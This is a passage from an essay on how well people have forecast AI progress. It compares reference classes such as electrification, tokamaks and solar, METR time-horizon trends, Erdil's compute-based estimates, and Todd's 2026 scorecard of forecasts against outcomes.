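Individual benchmarks have been less smooth. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score went from 2% to 24% with one model, o3, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also forecast whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with Christiano giving it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least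 twice as likely as Christiano did, so the result at least doubles the odds in his favour, which is real but weak evidence.

Neither man's claim about the economy has had a proper test, because world output is growing at its usual rate. They now disagree largely about whether AI's help with AI research will keep compounding. If it does, a smooth curve could still become very steep within months.

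### The argument from electrification

American factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electricity, because owners had to rebuild them around small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI will follow a similar path. They say a general-purpose technology changes the economy only when organisations reorganise their work around it, which happens slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Because AI is a technology of this kind, they expect its effects to take decades, however fast the models improve.

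Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also say that readers who came to agree with them after being disappointed by GPT-5 may have misunderstood their view. The view is about adoption, so the quality of a new model wouldn't show whether it is right. For the same reason, it is compatible with everything Kokotajlo and Christiano say about capabilities.

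AI adoption has so far been faster than electricity's. In 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. At the end of 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT, people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The comparison makes sense because AI runs on computers and networks that offices already have. However, a share of tasks isn't the same as a share of power, and asking a chatbot for help changes a workplace less than installing a motor does. Todd agrees that AI hasn't yet had large effects on employment and total output, but he and most other forecasters didn't expect it to by now.

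The analogy is weakest for AI research itself. An AI company can use its own model for research on the day it finishes training, without waiting for an industry to retrain or a regulator to approve it, whereas electric motors did little to help engineers invent better motors. Slow adoption elsewhere might therefore delay AI's economic effects without delaying progress in AI, except by reducing the revenue that pays for it. Some evidence here also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI research depends on judgment too. Models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this didn't surprise him, as Newsroom America reports.

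### How the choice of reference class decides the answer

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. Solar modules and lithium-ion cells suggest decades of steady progress, tokamaks suggest a slowdown once the next machine becomes too expensive, and expert systems suggest a collapse in funding. AI has something in common with each: it attracts more and more customers, it needs larger and larger investments, and investors have lost faith in it twice. The historical data don't show which similarity matters most, so two careful people can start with the same facts, choose different reference classes, and reach opposite forecasts.

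Some reference classes are clearly poor guides to AI. Most of the technologies in the patent study by Singh and his co-authors improve far more slowly than AI, so a forecaster who treated AI as a typical patented technology would have greatly underestimated its progress. But we can see this easily only because AI already has a track record.

Forecasts based on AI's own past have the same problem. In January 2026, a forecaster could have started from METR's estimated 5.3-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, and extended the trend by a year. METR had just published doubling times for three periods.

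| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The highest forecast is almost five times the lowest after only one year. The estimate in November was about 40 hours, so the forecast based on the middle period was the closest, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Nobody had a strong reason to choose that period in January. Cotra knew that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours and that growth might have sped up, so she raised her forecast only to 24 hours. Forecasters can also assume that growth will keep accelerating. In a later essay, Cotra notes that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

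Forecasters can reduce the risk of choosing a misleading reference class by picking it before looking at its outcome, and by matching cases to AI according to what drives or limits progress. Tokamaks are a good guide to AI if the cost of the next training run becomes the main constraint, and a poor one if better algorithms keep making large runs unnecessary. The forecast then depends on a question that researchers can investigate. Averaging several classes also reduces the effect of a single bad choice, but forecasters still have to judge how much weight to give each one.

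### Extrapolation and first principles

In his essay for Epoch AI, Erdil says he thinks extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do at a basic level, but badly for tasks it can't yet do at all. In 2013 the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify step by step, which neural networks soon disproved. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that didn't include programming, mathematics or question answering. Extrapolating from the abilities it listed would have missed most of what people now use AI for.

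A more recent example in the essay is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that language models would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work exposed to the models (about 20%), the share of that work that would be profitable to automate (about 23%), and the resulting cost savings (roughly 15%). Erdil finds this reasonable for slightly better versions of the 2024 models, but he expects most of the gains to come from tasks those models couldn't do.

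His alternative starts from the comparison with the human brain: developers already have enough computing power to match a human lifetime of learning, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one, and physical limits suggest that this took no more than about 10⁴⁵ operations. Developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by 2025. Erdil assumes that the number needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between their total and evolution's. If their total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a 16 to 20% chance of finding one by then. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher, since more computing power can make up for a worse algorithm.

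The calculation avoids the choice of a start date but depends just as much on the upper limit. If 10³⁵ operations were certainly enough, the same method would give between 33 and 60%. Earlier estimates have similar problems. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 10¹⁶ operations a second and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. Erdil's figure for the brain is ten times lower, which would move the date by almost seven years at one doubling every two years.

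Reasoning about limits has a mixed record in other fields too. It was right about clock speeds, but battery prices fell below the minimum estimated from the cost of the materials in the packs, because manufacturers switched to cheaper materials. Reasoning from first principles seems more useful for working out what is possible, or which tasks should be easier, than for predicting dates. Erdil argued in March 2025 that scientific reasoning might be easier for AI than perception and movement, because evolution has given people very efficient algorithms for perceiving and moving. Progress in mathematics since then supports his argument.

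### How good were recent forecasts of AI?

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what had happened. He included his own, some of which he had made for a forecasting panel in August 2025.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
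| Most forecasters: an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, median in December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |

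Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, and the general public did worst at forecasting AI progress. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and Todd says it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, much as Cotra did. He also measured gains on benchmarks in percentage points instead of odds. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles a model's odds of solving a problem, so an equivalent rise from 10% would take it to nearly 20%, not 12%.

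The record is good evidence that forecasters reacted too slowly when progress sped up in 2024. It is much weaker evidence that they will be too slow in future, because most of the misses came from that one speed-up. Twenty forecasts that all assumed the old rate of progress are closer to one independent test than to twenty. If progress slowed in 2027, forecasters who had learned to extend the fast trend would all predict too much progress.

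The timing of Todd's comparison also makes forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress more than they did. In October, a forecast for the end of 2026 already counts as too slow if AI has beaten it, but a forecast that is too fast can't be proved wrong until the year ends. For example, Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may prove too high. His list also leans towards benchmarks with answers that a computer can check, where AI has improved most.

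Other forecasters did better on the same benchmarks. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The largest miss was 20 percentage points, on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. These forecasts still tended to underestimate AI, but the claim that almost everyone underestimated it is too strong.

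The scenario *AI 2027* was one of the more accurate forecasts, though many readers in 2025 considered it wildly aggressive. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as they had described, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Todd estimates 70 to 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but the scenario was specific enough for others to check. For example, it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

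Earlier AI forecasts often erred the other way, toward optimism. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years (it took 39) and Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that a machine would have average human intelligence within eight. The archive collects only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often forecasters were too optimistic. A 2016 survey is more informative because its questions were recorded in advance. In it, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Seven years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that, taken together, they had got the pace "just right".
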